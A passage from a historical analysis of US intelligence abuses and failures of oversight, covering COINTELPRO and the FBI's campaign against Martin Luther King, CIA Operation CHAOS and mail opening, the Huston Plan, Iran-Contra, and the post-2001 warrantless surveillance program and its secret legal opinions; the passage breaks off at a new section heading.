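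FBI officials argued that they were preventing violence. The Klan program is their best example, because many of its targets were violent and agents mostly kept to the groups on the original list. But the officials reasoned that smaller groups would commit less violence, which made anyone who might join a target. In the New Left program, about 39 percent of actions were attempts to keep people from speaking, teaching, writing or publishing, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976).

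### The campaign against Martin Luther King

The FBI opened a security investigation of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference in 1962 because it suspected that two of Martin Luther King Jr.'s associates were Communists, according to a congressional report in the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records*. APM Reports' *King's FBI File* recounts that the FBI tapped King's home and office telephones with Attorney General Robert Kennedy's permission. The FBI never showed that the Communist Party was directing Stanley Levison, one of the two associates, while he advised King. In April 1964, the FBI's New York office reported that Levison was not under the party's influence, according to The New York Review of Books.

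By then the FBI was trying to destroy King's reputation. In December 1963, four months after the March on Washington, officials met for nine hours at headquarters to discuss how to neutralize him "as an effective Negro leader." They told agents to keep gathering information on his personal life so that they could use it to discredit him. About two weeks later, agents hid a microphone in his room at the Willard Hotel in Washington. They planted at least 14 more in his hotel rooms over the next two years, examined his tax returns and looked for a secret foreign bank account.

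In late 1964, shortly before King received the Nobel Peace Prize, the FBI mailed him an unsigned letter and a tape prepared to be untraceable to the government. The writer told King that he was finished, hinted that the tape might become public, and gave him 34 days to do the "one thing left" to do. The letter ended, "There is but one way out for you." King's associates said he took it as an attempt to make him kill himself. At about the same time, the FBI was apparently offering tapes and transcripts to reporters.

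The Church Committee documented many smaller efforts against King. The FBI asked Cardinal Spellman to stop King from meeting the pope, urged two colleges not to give him honorary degrees, and tried to block a $3 million Ford Foundation grant to the SCLC. It also contacted members of Congress and prepared off-the-record testimony about King for Hoover to give the House Appropriations Committee. In March 1968 FBI headquarters was still telling agents to neutralize King, in case he abandoned nonviolence and became a "messiah" for militant Black nationalists. After his assassination the next month, agents proposed ways to harass his widow.

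The FBI filed much of this work under its investigation of King rather than COINTELPRO. The total of 2,370 approved actions therefore understates the disruption, and the FBI's captions are a poor guide to which of its work was only surveillance. Ordinary interviews could also be disruptive without being labeled COINTELPRO. An employer might throw away an anonymous letter, but would pay attention if an FBI agent came to the office and called an employee a subversive.

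### What attorneys general and Congress heard

Hoover's staff ordered agents never to reveal the newer programs outside the FBI, but Hoover had told some senior officials about the first one. In May 1958 he wrote to Attorney General William Rogers and an aide to President Eisenhower that the FBI had a program "designed to promote disruption" within the Communist Party, using informants and anonymous mailings. He prepared a similar briefing for Eisenhower's cabinet that November. In January 1961 he sent a vaguer account to Robert Kennedy, the incoming attorney general.

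In 1965 Hoover wrote to Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach that the FBI was "seizing every opportunity to disrupt" Klan groups. Katzenbach's reply congratulated the FBI on its informants, and the FBI took this as approval of the whole program. Katzenbach later testified that he had never heard of COINTELPRO and had not imagined such misconduct. His successor, Ramsey Clark, received a ten-page memo in 1967 that mentioned "provoking scandal" among Klan leaders. Clark testified that he either had not read those passages or had not read them carefully.

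Congress may have heard more. FBI staff wrote briefing papers for Hoover's secret testimony to the House Appropriations subcommittee for seven budget years between 1958 and 1967. The paper for 1963 described "disruptive techniques and psychological warfare" against Communists, including packing their audiences and getting halls to cancel their meetings. No transcripts exist, so nobody can be sure what Hoover told the members.

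The Church Committee found no record that any of these officials objected or asked for details. They acquiesced in secret action against Communists and the Klan, who had few defenders in Washington. But the FBI could not show that it had told anyone outside the Bureau about its later and less popular choices of target, the Socialist Workers, Black groups and the New Left. None of its letters or briefings mentioned the techniques most likely to hurt people. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and another that he could not have stopped it.

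### Operation CHAOS

The 1947 act barred the CIA from internal security work, so threats at home were the FBI's job. The CIA could still investigate whether foreign governments were supporting American protesters, but it could hardly do so without learning who the protesters were and what they did. CHAOS had this problem from the beginning, according to *Special Operations Group*, a chapter of the Rockefeller Commission's 1975 report.

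President Johnson could not believe that so many Americans would oppose the Vietnam War without foreign help. Under continuing pressure from him, CIA director Richard Helms set up a special group in August 1967 to look for foreign connections. It gathered what every intelligence agency knew about the peace movement, mostly from FBI reports, and Helms delivered the resulting study to Johnson on November 15. The CIA found little evidence of foreign involvement and no sign of significant foreign money.

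Johnson kept asking, and in September 1968 Helms sent him "Restless Youth," a paper that traced student radicalism to social and political alienation at home. In February 1969 Helms gave a copy to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, and warned him that the section on American students covered "an area not within the charter of this Agency." The White House therefore had written notice that the CIA had gone beyond its legal role.

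In June 1969 Nixon's aide Tom Charles Huston told the CIA that the president wanted another report, and asked what gaps in its coverage it could fill. Ten days later the CIA answered that there was very little evidence of communist funding or training, and none of communist control. Further reports in June 1970 and January 1971 also found no foreign control. Nixon's staff, like Johnson's, took such findings as a reason to look harder. CHAOS grew to 52 employees, partly because the CIA was trying to prove that its negative answer was right.

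Helms did turn some requests down. In March 1968 he rejected a plan to place agents in American peace and Black Power groups because it appeared to exceed the CIA's authority. From late 1969, however, CHAOS recruited fewer than 30 agents of its own. Most reported only on trips abroad, but three also spied on Americans at home. One went to Washington in 1971 to get close to the organizers of the "May Day" antiwar demonstrations. An agent from a related CIA project advised a congressional campaign and gave CHAOS reports on it. Helms testified that he had not known about the three agents' domestic work.

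The files grew much larger than the question required. Over six years, CHAOS opened about 13,000 files, including files on 7,200 American citizens, and indexed the names of more than 300,000 people and organizations by computer. It sent more than 3,000 memos to the FBI. Analysts had little time to judge what was relevant, so they indexed every name they found in intelligence reports. They opened a file on the publisher Grove Press because it had published a book by Kim Philby, a British official who had spied for the Soviet Union, and they added reviews of a sexually explicit film to the file when the company released one.

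CHAOS staff worked in a vaulted basement and avoided most of the CIA's internal checks. In November 1972 they refused to let the inspector general's staff see their files. The CIA also hid the operation from a White House budget team, and investigators found no indication that anyone had asked the general counsel whether it was legal. More than 600 employees had received formal briefings on CHAOS, and in 1971 a group of middle managers questioned whether it was proper. According to a December 1972 memo, Helms believed the CIA could not end a legitimate operation just because some employees disliked it.

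### Opening the mail

The CIA and FBI ran 12 mail-opening programs between 1940 and 1973, all of them illegal, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). David Robarge, a CIA historian, writes that the CIA ran four of these, in New York, Hawaii, New Orleans and San Francisco. The New York program was by far the largest and handled mail to and from the Soviet Union from 1952 to 1973.

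In the New York program, CIA officers at first only copied the names and addresses of senders and recipients from the outsides of envelopes, a practice called a mail cover. In 1955 James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief, proposed also opening about 400 letters a month, and Helms, then a senior operations official, approved the plan. By the end the CIA had recorded the outsides of more than 2.7 million letters and opened more than 215,000. It opened about 850 a month on average over the 21 years, roughly twice what Angleton had proposed. CHAOS staff gave the mail openers a watch list of Americans, and the FBI, which learned of the program in 1958, also sent requests.

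The Rockefeller Commission's *The CIA's Mail Intercepts* reports that three postmasters general and one attorney general learned of the New York project "to varying degrees." Robarge adds that postmasters general and chief postal inspectors agreed to mail covers, but that only one inspector, a former CIA officer, clearly knew that the CIA was opening letters. Permission for a mail cover gave CIA officers access to the letters but did not make opening them legal.

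The mail-opening program provided some information on Soviet censorship and secret writing, and leads on possible spies. Angleton defended its value, but internal reviews in the 1960s concluded that the CIA learned too little to justify the effort and the risk of scandal. The program continued for years afterward. James Schlesinger, Helms's successor, ended it in 1973 after William Colby, then the CIA's operations chief, advised him that the political risk was not worth taking.

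### The Huston Plan

In 1970 the agencies had a chance to get a president's permission for many of these practices. On June 5 Nixon met the heads of the FBI, CIA, NSA and Defense Intelligence Agency and demanded better intelligence on domestic radicals. On June 25 they signed a joint report that listed the restrictions on their work and options for relaxing them. In footnotes, Hoover objected to most of the changes. Huston then recommended that Nixon allow mail opening, break-ins, wider electronic surveillance and more informants on college campuses. He told the White House that mail opening and break-ins were illegal but argued that the benefits outweighed the risks.

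Nixon's chief of staff told Huston on July 14 that the president had approved the plan. Huston sent instructions to the agencies on July 23. Hoover protested to Attorney General John Mitchell, who had not known about the plan and took the objections to Nixon. Nixon withdrew his approval, and by July 28 Huston was recalling the instructions.

Hoover had cut back some of the FBI's riskier methods, such as break-ins, in the 1960s and did not want to be blamed for restoring them without clear written authority. He was not defending civil liberties in general, since COINTELPRO was still going on.

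The withdrawal did not end the practices. Frank Church pointed out at the Church Committee's hearings on mail opening that intelligence officers had already been opening letters for years when Huston asked for permission. In their June report, the agencies had told Nixon that secret mail opening had stopped, but the CIA was still doing it in New York and continued for more than two years after Nixon changed his mind. The CIA kept recruiting agents for CHAOS until July 1972, and the NSA's watch lists were longest in early 1973. Nixon had knowingly approved illegal methods, but the agencies had also misled him about whether they were using one of them.

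### The burglary in Media and the New York Times

On March 8, 1971, a group calling itself the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, stole files and sent them to newspapers. Some of the documents carried the word COINTELPRO, which nobody outside the FBI recognized. On April 27, the FBI formally ended all its COINTELPRO programs for "security reasons." Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, later sued for more records under the Freedom of Information Act.

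The FBI's instructions ending COINTELPRO still allowed agents to propose similar actions in exceptional cases, filed under individual investigations. When the Church Committee asked about later actions, the FBI first replied that it had found none, and then produced two. The committee itself discovered a third, in which the FBI gave friendly newspapers information about a lawyer's political background to discredit the lawyer and a client, four months after the programs ended. Investigators could not determine how many other cases existed without searching more than 500,000 files.

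Colby, by then the CIA's director, met Seymour Hersh before the New York Times published Hersh's December 1974 article on the CIA's domestic spying. Colby wanted to correct what he thought were exaggerations, but the article still described a "massive, illegal" operation against dissidents and linked it to Angleton's staff. "Massive" describes the CIA's files better than its spying inside the country, which involved few agents. Colby had restricted CHAOS in August 1973, and the CIA had closed it in 1974, before the article appeared.

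Ford set up the Rockefeller Commission on January 4, 1975, partly hoping to prevent a congressional investigation. In its report that June, the commission called some of the CIA's domestic operations "plainly unlawful." It accepted that the CIA probably needed some background on protesters to judge whether they had foreign ties, but found that CHAOS had collected too much and that using the three agents to spy at home exceeded the CIA's authority. Many people then considered the report a whitewash. According to the History News Network's *Gerald Ford White House Altered Rockefeller Commission Report in 1975*, Ford's staff removed an 86-page section on assassination plots and edited other passages over the objections of senior commission staff. The findings against CHAOS are more believable because they came from an inquiry the White House was trying to control.

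### Who paid for it

The first official review of COINTELPRO ended without a criminal investigation. In January 1974 Attorney General William Saxbe asked Henry Petersen, who had questioned the NSA's watch lists the year before, to lead a committee of Justice Department lawyers and FBI agents. The lawyers worked from FBI summaries that omitted the targets' names, and they could check only samples against the originals. One legal memo argued that the programs amounted to a criminal conspiracy against free speech, and another rejected that view.

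Petersen's committee advised against prosecution because the public and Congress had demanded action against extremists, Hoover had approved each program, and the interference with free speech had been "insubstantial." The Church Committee objected that Petersen's committee had reached the last conclusion by treating each kind of action as a small percentage of the total, and that poisonous letters to spouses were not insubstantial to the couples even if they made up only one percent of the actions. Petersen's committee had also recommended that Saxbe forbid such programs without the attorney general's approval, but Saxbe never issued the order.

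Clarence Kelley, Hoover's successor as FBI director, said in 1974 that if the FBI had done less, it would have been "an abdication of its responsibilities to the American people." In April 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi announced that the Justice Department would notify some of the victims, which meant its lawyers would have to read the FBI's original files for the first time.

At the CIA, Colby forced Angleton to retire after Hersh's article. The Justice Department decided in January 1977 not to prosecute anyone for the CIA's mail opening. Some of COINTELPRO's targets did better in court than the NSA's targets had. In 1986 a federal judge awarded the Socialist Workers Party $264,000 for the FBI's disruption, break-ins and use of informants.

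The best-known criminal convictions concerned FBI break-ins in the early 1970s at the homes of people connected to the Weather Underground, a radical group that had carried out bombings. In 1980 a jury convicted two former senior FBI officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, of conspiring to violate those people's rights. The judge fined them but did not send them to prison, and President Reagan pardoned both in 1981.

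## Iran-Contra and operations paid for outside Congress's budget

In 1984 Congress used its control of the budget to cut off the CIA's support for a war in Nicaragua. President Reagan's staff kept the war going for two more years with money from foreign governments, private donors and secret sales of American missiles to Iran.

Two long investigations produced most of the evidence. House and Senate select committees reported in November 1987, and the U.S. Congress's *Report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1988) is an abridged edition of their report. Lawrence Walsh, an independent counsel whom judges appointed to investigate possible crimes, finished in 1993, and the Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* summarizes his main findings. An earlier board under John Tower, once the Church Committee's senior Republican, reported to Reagan in February 1987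 and criticized him for leaving too much to his staff. The board had less evidence, and Walsh later concluded that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had known far more about the missile sales than he told it.

### What the Boland Amendments barred

In December 1981 Reagan signed a finding that authorized the CIA to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. His officials first told Congress that the aim was to stop weapons from reaching guerrillas in El Salvador. Many members suspected that he shared the Contras' goal of overthrowing the Sandinistas.

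Congress responded with a series of spending restrictions named after Representative Edward Boland. The first became law in December 1982, after the House approved it 411 to 0. It barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua" or of provoking fighting between Nicaragua and Honduras. The CIA could keep supporting the Contras for other purposes. For the next fiscal year, Congress limited the aid to $24 million.

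Congress passed the strictest version in October 1984, after newspapers reported that the CIA had helped mine Nicaragua's harbors. It barred money available to the CIA, the Defense Department or "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities" from directly or indirectly supporting military operations in Nicaragua. A third version, in force from December 1985, kept the ban but let the agencies give the Contras intelligence and communications equipment. Congress also approved $27 million in nonmilitary aid in 1985 and restored military aid on October 18, 1986.

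The ban's wording left room for argument over whether it covered the staff of the National Security Council, the White House aides who advise the president and coordinate the departments. According to the *Report on the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), one of Reagan's national security advisers thought it did and another thought it did not, but neither asked for a legal opinion.

### North takes over from the CIA

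Reagan told his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, to keep the Contras together "body and soul." McFarlane gave the job to Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the National Security Council staff. In May 1984 a senior CIA officer, Duane Clarridge, had introduced North to Contra leaders and told them that North would take his place if Congress cut off the money.

North raised funds, arranged arms deliveries and gave military advice. The CIA's station chief and the American ambassador in Costa Rica helped him, and the NSA supplied secure communications equipment. John Poindexter, who succeeded McFarlane in December 1985, called North "the switching point that made the whole system work." Poindexter kept North's job title modest so that North would attract less attention.

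### Donations, missiles and the Enterprise

According to the U.S. Congress's *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the administration secretly raised $34 million for the Contras from other countries between June 1984 and early 1986. Saudi Arabia gave $32 million of this, starting at $1 million a month, and Taiwan gave the rest. The Sultan of Brunei agreed to give another $10 million, but a mistake in the account number misdirected the money.

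Private fundraisers collected about $10 million from wealthy Americans. Large donors received briefings from North and photographs with Reagan. Only about $2.7 million went to the Contras or to the companies supplying them, and most of the rest paid for the fundraisers' salaries and expenses.

Donors at first paid into accounts the Contras controlled. From July 1985, North steered the money to "the Enterprise," a network of companies and Swiss bank accounts run by retired Air Force general Richard Secord and businessman Albert Hakim. Some companies collected money, others held it for use in a particular region, and others bought weapons or ran aircraft, so that exposing one company would not expose them all. The Enterprise acquired several planes, a ship and an airstrip in Costa Rica.

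The Enterprise's largest source of income was Iran, which needed weapons for its war with Iraq. Militants in Lebanon with ties to Iran were holding American hostages. In August and September 1985, with Reagan's approval, Israel sent Iran 504 American-made antitank missiles, and the militants released one hostage. In November Israel shipped 18 antiaircraft missiles, and the militants released nobody. Weinberger and Secretary of State George Shultz objected repeatedly, but in 1986 the United States itself began selling missiles to Iran, with the Enterprise as middleman.

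North helped set prices that would leave a surplus. In February 1986, for instance, the Enterprise received $10 million for 1,000 antitank missiles and paid the CIA $3.7 million for them. About $5.5 million was left after transport and other costs. Congressional investigators later reconstructed the Enterprise's accounts from the ledgers of the Swiss firm that kept its books.

| The Enterprise, December 1984 to December 1986 | Millions of dollars |
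|---|---|
| **Received** | **48.0** |
| Missile sales to Iran | 31.3 |
| Weapons sales to the Contras | 11.3 |
| Donations | 3.9 |
| Weapons sales to the CIA, interest and other income | 1.5 |
| **Spent** | **35.8** |
| Contra operations | 16.5 |
| Missiles for Iran and related costs | 15.2 |
| Other covert projects | 3.1 |
| Other expenses | 1.0 |
| **Surplus** | **12.2** |
| Commissions for Secord, Hakim and a partner | 4.4 |
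| Secord and Hakim's private ventures and personal use | 2.2 |
| Left in accounts managed in Switzerland | 5.6 |

The Iran sales alone produced a surplus of $16.1 million, and at least $3.8 million of it went to support the Contras. The committees calculated the $3.8 million by subtraction. The Enterprise had about $1 million when the first Iranian money arrived in November 1985. It then received $2.4 million in donations for the Contras but spent $7.2 million on them, so the remaining $3.8 million must have come from the Iran sales. This "diversion" became the best-known part of the scandal, but the Saudis had given the Contras more than eight times as much.

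North and Poindexter testified that they had not known how much of the profit stayed with the Enterprise. Secord and his partners marked up the weapons they supplied to the Contras and the CIA by an average of 38 percent, though Secord had said the markup was 20 percent.

North also testified that CIA director William Casey wanted a permanent, self-financing organization to carry out covert operations without money from Congress. Two senior CIA officials doubted this, and Casey died in May 1987 without testifying. The Enterprise had already taken on work beyond Nicaragua and Iran. At North's request, it bought a ship for other covert operations, sent radios to a foreign political party and paid expenses for an attempt to free hostages.

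### Three findings and no notice

Statutes at the time required a presidential finding only when the CIA spent appropriated money on a covert action. They did not cover the National Security Council's staff, who were spending donated money. Reagan's orders required a written finding whichever agency carried out the action, but he signed none for North's Contra operation.

Reagan signed three findings on Iran. The first, from early December 1985, retroactively approved the November shipment. It described a plain exchange of missiles for hostages. Poindexter destroyed it a year later and testified that he did so because it would have embarrassed the president politically. McFarlane suggested in a computer message that the earlier shipments had been based on a "mental finding."

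A second finding, on January 6, 1986, authorized more shipments. The CIA's general counsel warned that sending them through Israel might violate the Arms Export Control Act, so on January 17 Reagan signed a third finding, under which the United States would sell the missiles itself. In it, he instructed the CIA's director not to tell Congress until he said otherwise. The administration later argued that telling Congress after the operation ended would still have met the law's timely notice requirement. Under that reading, a president could keep Congress uninformed for as long as an operation lasted.

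Another reporting rule failed because Congress had applied it only to covert arms transfers in which a single item was worth more than $1 million. Each missile cost less, so the executive branch did not have to report missile shipments worth $10 million or more in total.

### What officials told the intelligence committees

In August 1985 the New York Times reported that North was raising money for the Contras and giving them military advice. Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House intelligence committee, asked McFarlane about it in a closed meeting that September. McFarlane denied it, and wrote to the committee of his "deep personal conviction" that nobody on his staff had broken the law. Hamilton said he would take McFarlane at his word, and the committee dropped the matter. North later admitted that letters sent to Congress with McFarlane's signature were false.

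New press reports in 1986 led to another inquiry. On August 6 North met 11 members of Hamilton's committee in the White House Situation Room and told them he had not raised funds for the Contras or given them military advice. He later testified that he had lied to them. Hamilton thanked Poindexter for arranging the meeting. Poindexter replied "Well done" to a summary of what North had said.

That October, Elliott Abrams, the State Department official responsible for Latin America, told the committee that the government had no part in a supply flight that Nicaraguan soldiers had just shot down. Two senior CIA officials testifying beside him knew this was untrue and did not correct it. One of them, Alan Fiers, later said they were trying to "keep the spotlight off the White House," according to the Independent Counsel.

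Officials escaped oversight in this case by lying when asked directly. But Hamilton's committee also twice took their word about their own conduct, even though newspapers had already published the main charge. Hamilton later said he had been wrong to believe McFarlane, though he thought he had had little choice at the time.

### A plane and a magazine

On October 5, 1986, soldiers shot down a plane that belonged to the Enterprise, killing three crew members. The survivor, Eugene Hasenfus, told his captors that he worked for the CIA. Reagan said publicly that the government had no connection with the flight. On November 3 a Lebanese magazine, Ash Shiraa, revealed the arms sales to Iran, as the Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair* (2022) recounts.

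Attorney General Edwin Meese began an inquiry on November 21. The next day one of his aides found a memo by North describing the plan to send Iranian money to the Contras. Meese's team questioned North about it on November 23 but did not secure his files, and North shredded documents until at least four the next morning. Meese announced the diversion on November 25.

### Prosecutions and pardons

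Walsh charged 14 people, and 11 of them pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. Appeals judges overturned North's convictions in 1990 and Poindexter's in 1991. Congress had given both men immunity in return for their 1987 testimony, so prosecutors could not use it, and the judges ruled that the televised hearings had tainted trial witnesses' testimony.

Other charges failed because the executive branch would not declassify evidence. Joseph Fernandez, the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica, faced four counts of obstruction and false statements, but the case was dismissed after President George H. W. Bush's administration refused to release information he needed for his defense. A similar refusal by Reagan's administration had already ended the broadest charge against North, conspiracy to defraud the United States. The attorney general alone decides whether to release such information, even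 when the defendant works for the agency that classified it. Walsh warned that an attorney general could use this power to block almost any embarrassing prosecution that depended on secrets.

On December 24, 1992, Bush pardoned six people: Weinberger, McFarlane, Abrams, Fiers, Clarridge and Clair George, formerly the CIA's third-ranking official. Weinberger was less than two weeks from trial. He had concealed notes showing he knew about the 1985 missile shipments, and Walsh did not obtain them until late 1991. Weinberger's lawyers had planned to call Bush, Reagan's former vice president, as a witness. Bush had also failed to hand over a diary that investigators first requested in 1987.

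The congressional report blamed a "cabal of the zealots" on the Council's staff. The Independent Counsel rejected that description and traced the crimes to two policies that Reagan had set. The committees also held Reagan ultimately responsible, so the two accounts are closer than the quotation suggests. Neither investigation could prove that he knew of the diversion.

### The minority's constitutional case

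Three Republican senators joined all the Democrats in signing the committees' report, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Report Puts Ultimate Iran Blame on Reagan*. The other eight Republicans, among them Representative Dick Cheney of Wyoming, signed a minority report.

The minority argued that the Constitution makes the president the country's representative in foreign affairs. George Washington and later presidents had sent secret agents abroad without asking Congress. Even before the Constitution, Benjamin Franklin and a colleague had kept an offer of French aid from the Continental Congress for fear of leaks. Courts had described the president as the nation's "sole organ" in foreign relations. The minority concluded that Congress could not forbid a president to ask Saudi Arabia to help the Contras, or to encourage private citizens to help them. They argued that Congress also could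 not do this indirectly by refusing to pay the officials who made the requests, because its power over spending does not allow it to take over the president's duties.

The minority also argued, more narrowly, that the wording of the Boland Amendment did not cover the National Security Council. Congress had taken the phrase about agencies "involved in intelligence activities" from a 1980 law that, the minority said, deliberately left the council out. Congress also knew how to write a complete ban, since it had banned all government support for rebels in Angola in 1976. The minority accepted that a complete ban on military aid would have been constitutional, but denied that Congress had passed one for Nicaragua.

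The minority thought Congress shared the blame for the secrecy because it had changed its policy on Nicaragua almost every year. Congress had also put the strictest ban into a spending bill of about 1,200 pages that Reagan could not veto without risking a government shutdown just before an election. The minority noted that President Carter had also waited three to six months to tell Congress about secret operations during the Iran hostage crisis. But it called misleading Congress foolish, thought Reagan had withheld notice for too long, and found nothing to justify the diversion.

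The majority agreed that a president could urge other countries to give money directly to the Contras, but objected to officials taking control of the money and spending it. By law, gifts to the government must go to the Treasury, and only Congress can authorize spending them. The majority considered the Enterprise effectively part of the government because North decided what it bought. Hakim had said it could be treated as private when that was convenient: "Whichever they wanted to have, a private organization, it was private."

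That answer is persuasive about the Enterprise, but less so about the first Saudi payments, which went to the Contras' own accounts. Also, while the ban was in force, the administration never told Congress that it was unconstitutional. It said it was obeying the law, so neither Congress nor a court had a chance to respond to the constitutional argument.

When the New York Times revealed warrantless wiretapping in 2005, Vice President Cheney told reporters to read the Iran-Contra minority report to understand his views on presidential power, Savage recounts in *Takeover document*. Michael Malbin, who drafted the report, has objected to accounts that equate its view of the presidency with North's, but The New Republic's *Minority Report* disputes his objection.

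### How far the budget could stop it

Congress's funding cutoff did restrain the CIA, which stopped arming, feeding and supervising the Contras in 1984. In 1983, the agency had asked the Defense Department for free weapons to stockpile in case of a cutoff, but the department refused.

The ban did not stop the operation because officials could raise money from other things the government controlled. According to the U.S. Congress report, all of the Enterprise's income depended on North and on government resources, such as Army missiles and the goodwill of foreign rulers. Foreign donors could expect favors in return without Congress knowing. Nobody had to justify the spending beforehand or account for it later, and the Enterprise's ledgers recorded about $900,000 in payments with no specific purpose.

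In August 1991 Congress closed several of the gaps. The law now requires a presidential finding for covert action by any part of the government, even if the money does not come from Congress. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened. It must identify the agencies taking part and specify whether outsiders will help pay for the operation or carry it out. If Congress did not appropriate the money, intelligence agencies may spend it only on activities they report to the committees.

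Congress's investigators had recommended that it be notified of every finding within 48 hours, but the law still sets no deadline. In November 1990, Bush refused to sign an earlier bill that would have treated some requests to foreign governments or private citizens as covert actions in themselves.

The 1991 rules also depend on officials reporting money that Congress did not provide. When an agency needs appropriations, Congress can withhold them until it gets answers. Congress lacks that leverage over an operation with its own income, which could include an AI project funded by private investors.

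## Warrantless surveillance after 2001 and the secret legal opinions behind it

In October 2001 President George W. Bush ordered the NSA to begin intercepting communications inside the United States without court orders. FISA appeared to forbid this, but a Justice Department lawyer wrote in a secret opinion that the law could not bind the president. The program, code-named STELLARWIND, ran on Bush's authority until early 2007, though courts began authorizing parts of it in 2004.

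The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009) is a short public account by the inspectors general of five agencies. In 2015, the government released their longer classified report (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009) with many deletions.

### What the NSA collected

After the attacks of September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney asked CIA director George Tenet whether the NSA could do more. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, replied that it could do nothing more under its existing authority, then explained what would be useful if it had more authority. Cheney's counsel, David Addington, drafted an order, and President Bush signed it on October 4.

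Under the order, the NSA recorded international calls and emails when it believed one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. It also collected metadata in bulk. For telephone calls, the metadata recorded which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA gathered similar records of internet messages.

Analysts used the metadata for "contact chaining." They entered a suspect's telephone number, and software found the numbers in contact with it, then the contacts of those numbers. Bush's orders did not limit how many steps analysts could take, but analysts found that going beyond two was not useful. The NSA estimated in 2006 that analysts would see about one in every four million telephone records in the database.

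The first order also allowed the NSA to intercept calls between two people inside the country. Hayden said he did not realize this until Addington raised it at a later meeting, and that he told Addington the NSA would not do it.

FISA required a court order for most of this collection, because the NSA was taking the messages from cables inside the United States. The law made it a crime for officials to conduct electronic surveillance that no statute authorized. It allowed brief surveillance without an order in emergencies, but the attorney general first had to find that the case met the court's standard, and Hayden thought even that was too slow.

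Bush could have asked Congress to change the law. Within days of the attacks, the House intelligence committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment to FISA that would let the president order surveillance without court approval. On September 20, the NSA's general counsel asked the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, whether the idea had merit. The Offices of Inspectors General found no record of a reply. When Congress amended FISA in other ways that October, in the Patriot Act, almost none of its members knew the NSA was already working outside the law.

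### Forty-three authorizations

Bush renewed the program about every 45 days and had signed 43 authorizations by December 2006. Each renewal started with a memo on the terrorist threat. CIA analysts wrote the early memos, at first without knowing what they were for. Tenet's chief of staff then added a paragraph, originally supplied by the White House, recommending the surveillance and stating that terrorists had the ability and intent to attack the country again. If CIA lawyers thought a draft made a weak case, they asked the analysts for more information about threats.

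The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose opinions bind the executive branch, next checked that the threat was serious enough to make warrantless searches reasonable. The attorney general then certified the order's "form and legality." John Ashcroft certified the first order on the day he learned of the program.

No intelligence chief refused to sign a threat memo. The staff who wrote the later ones called them "scary memos" and understood that Bush would probably renew the program if a memo identified a threat. The ACLU's *Wiretap Report Questions Effectiveness Of Illegal NSA Spying* (2009) accused the White House of politicizing the memos. The DNI's inspector general, who examined those written from 2005 on, found that analysts had ample evidence that al-Qaeda was dangerous. But the memos did not routinely assess whether the program was reducing that danger,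 so an accurate warning could lead to renewal even if the program was ineffective.

### Yoo's argument

John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), issued the first legal opinion on the warrantless surveillance program on November 2, 2001. *Constitutionality of Expanded Electronic Surveillance Techniques Against Terrorists* (Yoo 2001) noted that President Bush had approved the surveillance four weeks earlier.

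Yoo conceded that Bush's order was "in tension with FISA," which by its terms was the only lawful way to conduct such surveillance. But he argued that the Constitution gives the president the power to gather intelligence for the country's defense, and that FISA would be unconstitutional if it took this power away. Courts prefer to interpret laws in ways that avoid conflict with the Constitution, so Yoo read FISA as merely a "safe harbor." On this reading, officials who obtained a court order could be sure they were acting legally, but the president could also act without one. Yoo wrote that only a clear statement from Congress could rule out this reading, and that FISA did not contain one.

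Yoo also argued that the surveillance did not violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. He thought the amendment did not protect foreigners abroad. He reasoned that because officials can search travelers at the border without a warrant, they could also intercept calls that cross it. He also argued that the amendment was meant mainly to restrain the police, not military operations. Finally, the Supreme Court had allowed drug tests and sobriety checkpoints without warrants when the government's needs outweighed people's privacy, and Yoo considered national security the most compelling need.

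### What Yoo left out

Patrick Philbin took over Yoo's work on the program in 2003. Jack Goldsmith, whom Yoo had recommended, became head of OLC that October. Both soon found serious problems with the opinions.

Yoo had not mentioned a section of FISA that allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. Congress had evidently considered wartime and set a limit, which made it hard to argue that FISA did not restrict the president in a war. Yoo also ignored *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that presidents have the least power when they act against the will of Congress.

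Yoo had also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so his opinions did not cover them even if his reasoning was sound. In January 2009 OLC disowned his claim that FISA contained no clear statement, calling it "not supported by convincing reasoning."

*Review of the Legality of the STELLAR WIND Program* (Goldsmith, 2004) offered a new justification. A week after the attacks, Congress had authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. Because armies have long intercepted their enemies' messages, Goldsmith reasoned that Congress had also approved surveillance of al-Qaeda, even inside the United States. If that was uncertain, he thought FISA should be read to avoid a constitutional conflict. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's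 Surveillance* (2009), he argued as a last resort that FISA would be unconstitutional if it stopped the president from defending the country in wartime.

Goldsmith therefore kept a version of Yoo's boldest claim. The 15-day rule is also a problem for his theory, because if a formal declaration of war allows only 15 days of surveillance without a court order, it is hard to see how a resolution that did not mention surveillance could allow years of it.

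Goldsmith also applied an easier test than usual. OLC gives its best view of the law when officials are still considering an action, but for a program already running it asks only whether reasonable arguments support continuing, according to a passage from the Justice Department's inspector general quoted by the national security blog emptywheel (2015). Goldsmith said OLC almost never had to advise on a program already under way, because the pressure to say yes to the president would lower the standard.

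### Who could read the opinions

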